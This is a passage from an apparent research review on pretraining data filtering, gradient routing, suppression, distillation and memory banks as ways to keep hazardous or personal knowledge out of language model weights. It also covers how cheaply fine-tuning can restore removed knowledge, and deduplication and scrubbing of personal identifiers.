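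A model that had never seen the hazardous text would be a more direct comparison. Deeb and Roger's untrained comparison model reached 31.2 percent on the birthdays, about the same as the 31.6 percent on cybersecurity after the full combination and retraining. The questions were different, so the match may be a coincidence. But if a model trained without the cybersecurity text also reached about 31 percent after the same retraining, the rise from 25.9 percent would not be evidence of hidden knowledge.

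## Does filtering the training data keep knowledge out of the weights?

Filtering can keep much of the knowledge of a whole topic out of a model, usually with little damage to its other abilities. A filtered model also tends to need more retraining than an unlearned one before it performs like a model trained on all the data. But anyone who has the removed text can train the model on it, and in recent experiments the computing for this cost less than $100.

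### Removing documents about a hazardous subject

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents on the kind of biology that WMDP tests.

The researchers started from about 15,000 papers on hazard-related biology. Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from each paper, then checked whether each term, taken by itself, was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if hazard-related papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its occurrences in their collection of biology papers. This left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A simple text search flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. It flagged 8.42 percent of documents in the main phase of training, which covered 500 billion tokens, and 9.36 percent in a final phase of 50 billion tokens with more scientific text.

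The strong filter deleted every flagged document. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it passed flagged documents to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, and deleted only those the classifier rejected, about 5 percent of all documents in that phase. Training for the filtered models repeated some of the remaining text to keep the total at 550 billion tokens.

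Using the classifier in both phases would increase training computation by 0.83 percent. However, a developer who later wants to filter something else has to train the model again. A computing contract worth $476,000 covered the pretraining runs for this project.

### Questions that need no knowledge

A filtered model can still pick the right answer on a multiple-choice test by exploiting how the questions are written. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions. When they gave three larger models the four options without the question, the models chose correctly 50 to 55 percent of the time.

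They corrected for this in two ways. They set aside the 405 questions that all three models had answered from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a test in which the model never sees the options together. It receives the question, and the tester compares the average probability per token that it gives to each of the four answers. This version leaves out 197 questions that make no sense without the list, such as those with "both A and C" as an option. The table gives accuracy in percent:

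| Model | All questions | Answerable from options alone | Other questions | Options not shown | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

With the options hidden, both filtered models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. On the 868 remaining multiple-choice questions, they beat chance by about half as much as the unfiltered model did. That margin may come partly from knowledge that got past the filter and partly from skill at eliminating wrong options.

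The filtered models could also have done worse simply because they had seen fewer biology quizzes. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions, with hazardous biology removed. Both gained about 2 points on the 868 questions, so the gap between them remained.

Filtering barely changed general abilities. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. The weakly filtered model scored 7 points higher than the unfiltered one on one reading test, which suggests that scores vary between training runs and that a difference of a point or two means little.

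These results may be better than a developer would get on another subject. The papers used to build the blocklist came from a collection that includes the sources of the test questions, so the filter and the test were unusually well matched. The models were also weak for their size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50 percent on the standard test.

### Filtering single tokens

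A page about genetically modified crops may contain one sentence on vaccines. A document filter has to delete the whole page or let the sentence through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared document filters with filters that act only on the relevant tokens. They tried to keep out medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of related biology. They chose medicine because they couldn't afford models large enough to have dangerous abilities.

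Rathi and Radford tested two token filters. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text, so the model can use them as context, but training does not adjust the parameters to predict them. Rathi and Radford note that a masked token can still influence what the model learns about the surrounding text. Token removal doesn't train the model to predict the medical tokens either, and it replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

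Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling pages, since "virus" can mean an infection or malicious software. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into features that people can often describe in words. They selected 600 Gemma 2 9B features with medical descriptions. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it weakly activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. Running this procedure on all the training text would have taken too much compute, so they ran it on a sample and used the labels to train a much smaller classifier.

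Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters and varied the share of filtered tokens from 3 to 50 percent. When token filtering and document filtering worsened the prediction of medical text equally, token filtering worsened the prediction of biology papers less.

They measured the effect of each filter as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = C / C₀

C is the computation used to train the filtered model, and C₀ is the computation needed to train an unfiltered model to predict medical text equally well. For a 1.8-billion-parameter model, the slowdown, C/C₀, was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

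These figures can be converted to model sizes because Rathi and Radford increased the training data roughly in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the size. After document filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million. After token removal, it was about as good as an unfiltered model with 22 million. The smallest model they studied had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 is probably an extrapolation.

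On two medical exams, the filtered models of this size scored close to chance. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably drop, but token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. Token filtering made the models' written answers to common health questions much less accurate than document filtering did. The paper reports the drop in correctness as tenfold in one passage and up to twentyfold in another.

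### Why small models show less effect

The slowdown grew with model size for every filter. In these experiments, the prediction error on medical text fell roughly as a power of the computation used for training, but it fell more slowly for filtered models. Suppose the error is A·C^(−a) without filtering and B·C^(−b) with it, where b is smaller than a. Setting the two errors equal gives

slowdown = (B/A)^(1/a) × C^(1 − b/a)

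The exponent of C is positive, so the slowdown increases with computation. For example, if b is half of a, multiplying computation by 100 multiplies the slowdown by 10.

Filtering has less effect on a small model because the model learns little about a specialized subject even from unfiltered data. A larger model would have learned much more from the removed text. Rathi and Radford found that their unfiltered models below 1.8 billion parameters did too badly on medical exams to show any effect of filtering. Even at 1.8 billion, they had to train on educational web pages, because a model trained on ordinary ones also did badly. This agrees with the frequency threshold that Gu and colleagues found.

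A small filtered model can therefore show a small slowdown even if it has retained little of the removed knowledge, because the unfiltered version may not have learned much of it either.

### What filters miss and what else they remove

A filter can delete useful text, let unwanted text through, or both. On a labelled test set, the blocklist used by O'Brien and colleagues caught 98 percent of hazard-related documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazard-related. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells), so it would remove a harmless page that mentions both.

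The proportion of harmless documents is probably higher in ordinary web text, where hazardous papers are rarer than in the test set. When the researchers set the classifier to require stronger evidence before rejecting a document, it rejected only 0.94 percent of documents in the main phase, about a ninth of those the blocklist had flagged. They chose to err on the side of deleting too much.

Rathi and Radford tested how classifier errors affect filtering by randomly reversing some of their classifier's labels. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting it to remove anything remotely suspicious. With enough training, this kept out most of the medicine and the models still learned other subjects, though less well than models trained with a more selective filter.

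Models can also learn from short fragments. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages, although its developers had tried to train it only on English. They expect that larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that a filter misses. Some harmless-looking text may also contribute to such a skill. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem, because models can sometimes infer general knowledge from separate pieces of information in their training data.

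### Training on the removed text

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether someone could restore the missing biology knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on the collection of hazard-related papers. They trained for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, or two passes through the collection. They report that the filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as the best models protected only after training. Many unlearning methods had failed within a few hundred steps.

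Fine-tuning the filtered models on unrelated Wikipedia text did not raise their scores on hazardous biology. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting), which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations on hazardous text. The model with circuit breaking must therefore have kept some of the biology, while the filtered models showed no sign of hidden knowledge.

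The advantage over unlearning was smaller in the medical experiments. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without the medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as one that had unlearned medicine with RMU. Models trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and those trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. The blocklist study measured accuracy on questions, whereas Rathi and Radford measured the prediction of whole papers. The blocklist may also have removed its subject more thoroughly than the medical document filter did.

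Ten thousand steps is not much for a determined attacker. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one full fine-tuning run of this kind takes about 10 hours on one high-end processor and costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They argue that the main obstacle would be collecting suitable text, noting that the WMDP questions and document collections cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker might not need a collection of that quality, and O'Brien and colleagues leave open how much of the effort could be skipped.

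Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering on protein language models, which learn to predict missing amino acids in protein sequences, much as text models predict missing words. Biologists use these models to estimate the effects of mutations. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins, then fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld sequences. Most of those sequences are public and therefore easy to find.

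Filtering initially made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins, but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning then closed the gap at every model size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one processor and cost $47 to $79. At the same hourly rate, it cost about $14 to $15 for the model with 650 million parameters, $1 to $1.50 at 150 million, and less than 15 cents at 35 million and below. Fine-tuning also slightly worsened predictions for other proteins.

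Training on permitted data also recovered some of the loss. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins improved its predictions for viral mutations, closing 63 percent of the original gap on one set of tests and 33 percent on another, less closely related set. The filtered model still did worse than an unfiltered one given the same extra training.

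The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and protein sequences differ from written text. Still, restoring filtered knowledge to a small language model probably also takes little computation, because each training step takes less computation in a smaller model and there is less knowledge to restore. Adding another safeguard during pretraining may increase the computation needed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens after also suppressing the unwanted subject.

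O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by having a language model rewrite the hazard-related papers with errors, then adding these false papers to the final phase of training. This brought no clear improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the papers made the models more familiar with biological vocabulary, which helped the models exploit clues in the test questions.

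### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can use information that it did not learn in training if that information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazard-related papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one.

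This limits what filtering can achieve for models connected to a search engine or a collection of documents. The researchers note that a person with the same access could also read the documents without the model. The model may still save them time or explain a text they would not otherwise understand.

Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to answer from an abstract in the prompt. A filtered model with circuit breaking lacked most of the knowledge and was also bad at using hazardous text that the user supplied. But none of the models resisted an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then put the abstract in the prompt. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences for open-weight models, but recommends other safeguards as well because of this weakness.

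### Filtering in released models

The clearest published figures for a recent release concern Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in October 2026. It has about 3 trillion parameters, far more than the small models discussed here. Moonshot's tests showed that the model got better at breaking into software as training went on. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in two later stages of training and removed that material from both, but kept general programming tasks.

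Moonshot then gave the model the source code of programs with recently disclosed flaws and a short hint, and counted how often it could take control of the program within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |
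| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open model) | 85.7% |

Removing the material prevented about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company's stated aim was only to keep its open models from being more capable at hacking than any existing model.

The result is weak evidence about filtering throughout pretraining, because Moonshot built the new model on the same base as Kimi K3. Anything the base had already learned about security probably remained. Finding and exploiting a flaw also depends on general programming skill, which the company deliberately preserved. The test is Moonshot's own, so outsiders can't repeat it, and the published results don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the lost 9.5 points.

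Developers of smaller open models publish much less. Maiwald and colleagues list Llama 3 and Gemma 3 among the text models whose developers filtered the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed several developers' statements about filtering harmful content, including Google's for Gemma 3, and found that none explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Whatever Meta filtered out of Llama 3's training text, the 8-billion-parameter version answered 70 percent of WMDP's biology questions correctly in tests by Che and colleagues.

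*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the developer removed duplicate and nearly duplicate passages to reduce memorization, along with sexual content and sensitive personal data. Its description of these steps does not include the number of items removed or a comparison with an unfiltered model, so we can't tell how much difference the filtering made.

The evidence is better for some open biological models. Before training ESM3-open, a protein model, its developers removed many viral proteins from the data. They reported that the model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly worse for other proteins. Evo 2, which models DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Maiwald and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on the excluded genomes improved some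 of the abilities this filter was meant to limit.

### From a whole topic to one fact

None of these experiments filtered isolated facts about private people, and the existing evidence is mixed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* adds that filtering narrow scientific topics has not produced durable safeguards.

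O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. They tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic content, and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. By their reasoning, filtering should work especially well for a rare fact, because very few documents contain it.

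The protein experiments partly support this. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, predictions got worse mainly for those families, even though the models still trained on other viral proteins. An arbitrary fact such as a birthplace should be even harder to infer from related data.

Finding every copy is a bigger problem when filtering out one fact than a whole topic. Hazardous biology has a distinctive vocabulary, and a filter that misses 2 percent of the papers can still lower a model's average score on a thousand questions. A page about Jitka Velhartová, the invented bookbinder, has no such vocabulary, so the developer has to rely on searching for her name. If a search has a 98 percent chance of catching each page about a person, independently of the others, its chance of catching all of them is 82 percent for ten pages and 36 percent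 for fifty.

A filter that misses one page may still keep a fact out of a small model, because models often fail to learn a fact from a single copy. Reducing fifty copies to one could therefore be nearly as good as removing them all. But this is not guaranteed, because even small models memorize a few unusual passages that appear only once in the training data.

Resistance to retraining also matters less for a private fact. Someone who wants to restore a model's knowledge of Velhartová's birthplace needs a text that contains it, and could just read that text. With virology, by contrast, they can train the model on papers they don't understand themselves. The more realistic attack on a private fact is the one Deeb and Roger used, which here would mean training the model on other people's birthplaces to bring out hers. If the developer has removed every page that gives or implies her birthplace,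 this attack has nothing to recover.

To filter out personal data, a developer has to know before training whose data to remove. Topics such as virology are easy to list in advance, but most people would learn only after a model's release that it had stored their details.

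## Can training itself make knowledge removable or hard to relearn?

A developer can also train on unwanted text but confine what the model learns from it to a chosen set of parameters, then delete those parameters before release. This method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does, because every page a filter misses trains the whole network. Other methods push the model away from a subject during pretraining, copy an unlearned model's behaviour into fresh parameters, or keep rare knowledge in a separate store.

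### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every parameter gets a gradient, which determines how it changes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed switching off some gradients depending on the text. In a layer with output a, their method replaces a with

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The model's predictions therefore stay the same. If the mask m is 1, the model learns through this output as usual, and if m is 0, it learns nothing through it.

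The first removal test used a 28-million-parameter model and simple children's stories. The aim was to make the model forget the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. Cloud and colleagues added extra neurons to some layers and trained the model so that learning from these stories was concentrated in those neurons. They then deleted the neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When some of the forest stories were unlabelled, this method removed more of what the model had learned from them than filtering, which leaves labelled stories out of training. This was true even after retraining on 64 forest stories. However, the model got worse at other stories. When every forest story was labelled, filtering made them hardest to relearn.

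One experiment with a 700-million-parameter model routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", into 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on ordinary web text even more than on hazard-related biology text. The model was then trained briefly on web text to repair the damage and retrained on two biology documents. Afterward, its loss was still 0.18 above the original level on biology text and 0.03 above it on web text. The removal was selective but modest, and retraining on two documents is a weak attempt to recover the knowledge.

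### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues suggest that labelling only part of the unwanted text can be enough because of an effect they call absorption. Training on the labelled part builds useful features in the removable region. Those features also help predict unlabelled text on the same subject, which leaves less error to push the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

In one experiment, researchers routed the word "California" to one dimension of a model's activations. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed there.

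### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved on this with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves some attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) and some feed-forward neurons in every block of the network. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Parameters used for prediction | Parameters that change |
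|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Reserved ones only |
| Labelled as wanted | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For unwanted text, the method calculates all gradients normally, then sets those of the unreserved parameters to zero just before the update. The original version blocked gradients partway through the calculation, which disturbed other parameters and still let unwanted text change some layers. Under the rule for wanted text, the network learns to work without the reserved parameters, which the developer sets to zero at the end of training.

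Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on 1.2 billion tokens of English stories and their Spanish translations. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each block for Spanish. To imitate a faulty classifier, they left some of the Spanish unlabelled. With 1 percent unlabelled, the model was almost as bad at Spanish as one trained with all the Spanish filtered out. Its English was about as good as that of a filtered model that had completed 80 percent of its training.

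They measured how much Spanish got into the remaining parameters with

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens

When 20 percent of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000. That is a leakage of 0.7 percent, compared with 100 percent by definition when a filter misses the same text. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

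This supports absorption, and so do direct measurements of the gradients. Unlabelled Spanish changed the reserved parameters proportionally more than the others, but the others still received gradients from Spanish nearly as large as those from English. Spanish is a favourable case for absorption because every Spanish page shares words and grammar with the labelled ones. An arbitrary personal detail shares much less with other text, so absorption may protect it less.

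### Biology in Wikipedia

The second SGTM experiment used labels with real errors, supplied by Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the tokens. A weak filter dropped only the biology articles, while a strict one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

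The table gives each model's compute penalty, which is the share of its training that an ordinary model could skip and still predict the text as well as the listed model does. A high penalty is good on biology text and bad on other text. The last column shows how much biology text it takes to retrain each model to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge | Retraining tokens |
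|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

The figures are negative because the filtered models used the saved training steps for other subjects. SGTM removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and preserved much more of the related subjects, but it also reduced general knowledge somewhat.

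SGTM was no harder to undo than strict filtering. Relearning biology took about two thirds as much biology text as the original training set contained in both cases, while a model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million tokens. When Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with filtered models that were equally good at general knowledge, its resistance to relearning was close to that of the weak filter. The SGTM model also regained biology knowledge faster at the start of retraining, which suggests that SGTM had removed some of it only superficially.

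These models were too small for a meaningful WMDP score, so the results are based only on prediction loss. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a user could supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, as with data filtering.

### Removable modules in larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related design, GRAM, in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM adds a small module for each restricted subject to every feed-forward layer. They trained their 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. On virology text, training always updated the virology module and updated the shared parameters about half the time.

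With complete labels, deleting the modules worked about as well as training separate filtered models. With half the labels missing, the model predicted text on the deleted subjects as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, compared with 85 percent for a filtered model. General language skills account for part of the 60 percent.

GRAM closely matched filtering at every model size, and both removed more as models grew. The evidence is weaker at 2 billion parameters and above, where Roland and colleagues trained each model only once. Their retraining attack used only about half a million tokens, and they expect a larger attack to recover more. They also did not test whether the separation lasts through the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

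Roland and colleagues suggest deleting such modules before publishing a model's weights. This may work less well for private facts, because the shared parameters also learn some of the time and might memorize a detail themselves. Roland and colleagues also mention concurrent work that isolates many individual facts, but at only one model size.

### Training against the unwanted subject

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, uses unwanted text to make a subject harder to learn later. To filter the documents, they ranked educational web pages by medical content and removed the top 20 percent of the text, which included 99 percent of the medical pages along with many others. They took examples for suppression from the top 5 percent, where nearly all pages were medical. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they applied one step of gradient ascent on these examples.

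Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but here ordinary training continues between the ascent steps and helps maintain the model's other abilities. Six other objectives balanced resistance and general performance less well.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned the models on medical papers from PubMed until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives the number of tokens this took, in millions:

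| Model size | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter + RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The advantage over document filtering grew from threefold to twentyfold, with little loss on general text. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of the largest model's pretraining tokens, and one high-end processor could handle that much text within minutes.

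The test also measures how well a model predicts medical papers more than what it knows about medicine. When the filtered 521-million-parameter model matched the unfiltered one on PubMed, it was slightly worse at medical questions than before fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their largest models for up to 16 million tokens. The suppressed models remained worse at medical questions than the document-filtered models, but by the end they were level with the token-filtered ones.

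A high loss before the attack can also be misleading. Training algorithms keep running averages of past gradients, and DETER keeps separate averages for learning and suppression. When learning and suppression shared the same averages, medical loss was far higher before the attack, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing the averages also damaged the model's biology knowledge much more than keeping them separate.

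Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once and did not vary the classifier's quality. Classifier mistakes could do more harm here than in filtering, because the model trains against any harmless page that ends up in the suppression set.

### Copying an unlearned model

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher's probabilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to separate what a model does from what its weights contain. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a second one on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages, by minimizing

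Σ p_teacher(v) × log(p_teacher(v) / p_student(v))

over all possible next tokens v. The two models came to behave almost identically, but the formerly bilingual one relearned Korean much faster. A student that started from random parameters and imitated the same teacher relearned it about as slowly as the teacher itself. A 300-million-parameter model that had to forget multiplication and division gave the same pattern. Even a perfect match in behaviour therefore doesn't show that unlearning has erased the knowledge.

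In practice no such ideal teacher exists, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers. Students that started from random parameters resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. The student can train on unlabelled text that still includes the unwanted material, because it copies the teacher's probabilities instead of the text. If an unlearned teacher no longer gives a high probability to "Brno" after Jitka Velhartová's name, the student would not learn it from her page. But anything the teacher still reveals can pass to the student.

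Starting from random parameters takes as many training steps as the original pretraining. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model only partly before distillation:

θ_student = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N

Here θ stands for the parameters, N is random noise and β sets its strength. Setting α to 0 leaves the parameters unchanged, and setting both α and β to 1 reinitializes them randomly. More heavily damaged models were more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining text.

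The results were weaker for Gemma 2 2B, a released model much larger than the ones that produced the strong results. Lee and colleagues tried to remove the knowledge that WMDP tests. They shrank the model's weights by a quarter, added no noise, and distilled it on an amount of text equal to 0.015 percent of its original training data. Relearning slowed down, but the MMLU score fell by an average of 4.88 percent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the distillation was too short.

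### Separate memory banks

Another design moves rare knowledge out of the core model. In the Apple study *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) grouped 3.2 billion web documents by similarity into 16 clusters, split each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and repeated the split twice more. Each cluster at the levels in use gets its own block of memory parameters. For each document or question, the system finds the matching clusters and attaches their blocks to the core model, so each block is trained only on text from its own cluster.

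The parameter bank greatly improved recall of rare facts. A 1.4-billion-parameter core with a 21-billion-parameter bank gave the right atomic number for 83 percent of the least-mentioned chemical elements, compared with 17 percent for a model without a bank. It used only about 10 percent more parameters for each question.

The only evidence on removal is a preliminary test that blocked a 410-million-parameter core from retrieving the best-matching sixteenth of its bank. Accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70 to 20 percent. This shows that the bank supplied many of the answers, but the test did not check whether retraining the core could recover them. Pouransari and colleagues say that their paper does not focus on privacy or knowledge editing.

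Deleting a block might also leave a fact behind, because the core had already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens of the same web data before the bank was added. The deletion would remove far more than one person's details, since the 4,096 clusters at the finest level used in the main experiments averaged about 780,000 documents each.

### Requirements, cost and scale

| Method | Needed before pretraining | Cost | Largest model in a removal test |
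|---|---|---|---|
| Removable parameters (SGTM, GRAM) | Subjects to remove, with labels for some of the text | About 5% of compute for SGTM; up to 10% more active feed-forward parameters for GRAM | 5 billion |
| DETER | Subject to suppress, with a classifier to rank all documents | About 2% more compute and 33–50% more memory during training | 1.03 billion |
| Distillation after unlearning | Nothing | 60–80% of the compute for retraining, at full strength | Gemma 2 2B, with a much weaker version |
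| Memory banks | Clusters of all documents, but no list of what to remove | Up to 1.7 times the compute of training a 160-million-parameter core alone | 410 million, blocking only |

Distillation is the only one of these methods that a developer can apply to an ordinary finished model after someone asks for a removal. It takes 60 to 80 percent of the compute needed for retraining, so it makes most sense for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, or who cannot label enough text to filter it. None of the removal tests targeted an isolated fact about a private person.

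## What can be done for a person whose data are in released weights?

Developers can protect personal data most effectively before they release the weights, by removing repeated text, masking identifiers, or limiting how much any one passage affects the model during training. After release, people in the European Union can ask the developer to erase their data, but the developer can change only its own copies and future versions.

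### Removing repeated text

Deduplication removes repeated passages from the training data. In one experiment that Xiong and colleagues review, a model trained on the original data produced ten times as many memorized tokens as models trained after exact repeats and near-duplicates were removed. They also cite a finding that memorization rises more than proportionally with the number of copies, so deduplication reduces memorization most for the most copied text.

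Standard deduplication looks for long repeated passages, typically of 50 tokens or more. An email address is much shorter, so it can remain in hundreds of otherwise different messages. Joshi and Smith (2025), in *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, tested ways to reduce this repetition. They fine-tuned a model on 10,000 messages from the Enron archive, in which one address appeared 879 times. One method deleted message headers with repeated addresses. Another kept the first copy of each address and replaced later copies with invented lookalikes, for example by keeping the surname and changing the first name and domain.

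They then gave the models 16,000 prompts from ordinary web text and counted how many of the archive's addresses appeared in the output. Averaged over the course of training, the output contained 0.31 percent of the addresses with the original data. Deleting headers reduced this to 0.08 percent, and replacing copies reduced it to 0.05 percent. Perplexity rose by 24 percent with deletion and by 6 percent with replacement. Replacement still leaves one genuine copy of every address in the data, and an invented address may belong to someone else.

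Neither kind of deduplication removes a fact that many pages state in different words. Suppose 20 pages each say in their own words that Jitka Velhartová, the invented bookbinder, was born in Brno. Deduplication keeps all 20 because no long passage repeats. In the earlier experiments on learning to use a fact, varied wording also helped models most. Deduplication therefore does more to stop a model from reciting her page than to stop it from answering "Brno" when asked where she was born.

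### Scrubbing identifiers

Scrubbing deletes or masks identifiers such as email addresses. Developers usually rely on pattern-matching programs, because tools based on language models are too slow for pretraining data. From their hand-checked samples, Subramani and colleagues estimated how many of their own program's matches in the Pile were real:

| Identifier | Matches | Estimated real ones | Share real |
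|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| Phone numbers | 1.28 million | 0.28 million | 22% |
| Phone numbers with +1 | 0.17 million | 0.03 million | 17% |

False matches damage harmless text. For example, 2147483647 is a standard limit in computer programs, but it looks like a phone number because it starts with 214, a Dallas area code. The OLMo developers cleaned their training data with an older set of detectors, which did much worse. Hardly any of the phone numbers those detectors flagged were real.

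These figures do not measure how many identifiers the programs miss, because the researchers checked only what the programs had flagged. Other evidence suggests that thorough cleaning is difficult. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) still found thousands of random-looking strings in OLMo's cleaned data, including cryptocurrency wallet addresses and file fingerprints. Most of these strings are not personal, but a wallet address can be. Pattern matching can't find a birthplace, because it looks like any other mention of a town.

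### When one person's data affect another's risk

Adding or removing some people's data can change what a model reveals about others. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on that text. They then prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of web text and counted an address as extracted if it appeared anywhere in the output.

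The first experiment used ten training sets containing 10 to 100 percent of the addresses, with each set including all the addresses in the smaller ones. With random sampling, the model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57 and the model trained on all of them revealed 283. The larger set had more addresses to reveal, but those from the smaller sets also became easier to extract. The model trained on everything revealed about 7.5 times as many addresses from the smallest set as a model trained on that set alone. In 41 of 45 comparisons between a smaller and a larger set, the model trained on the larger set revealed more of the smaller set's addresses.

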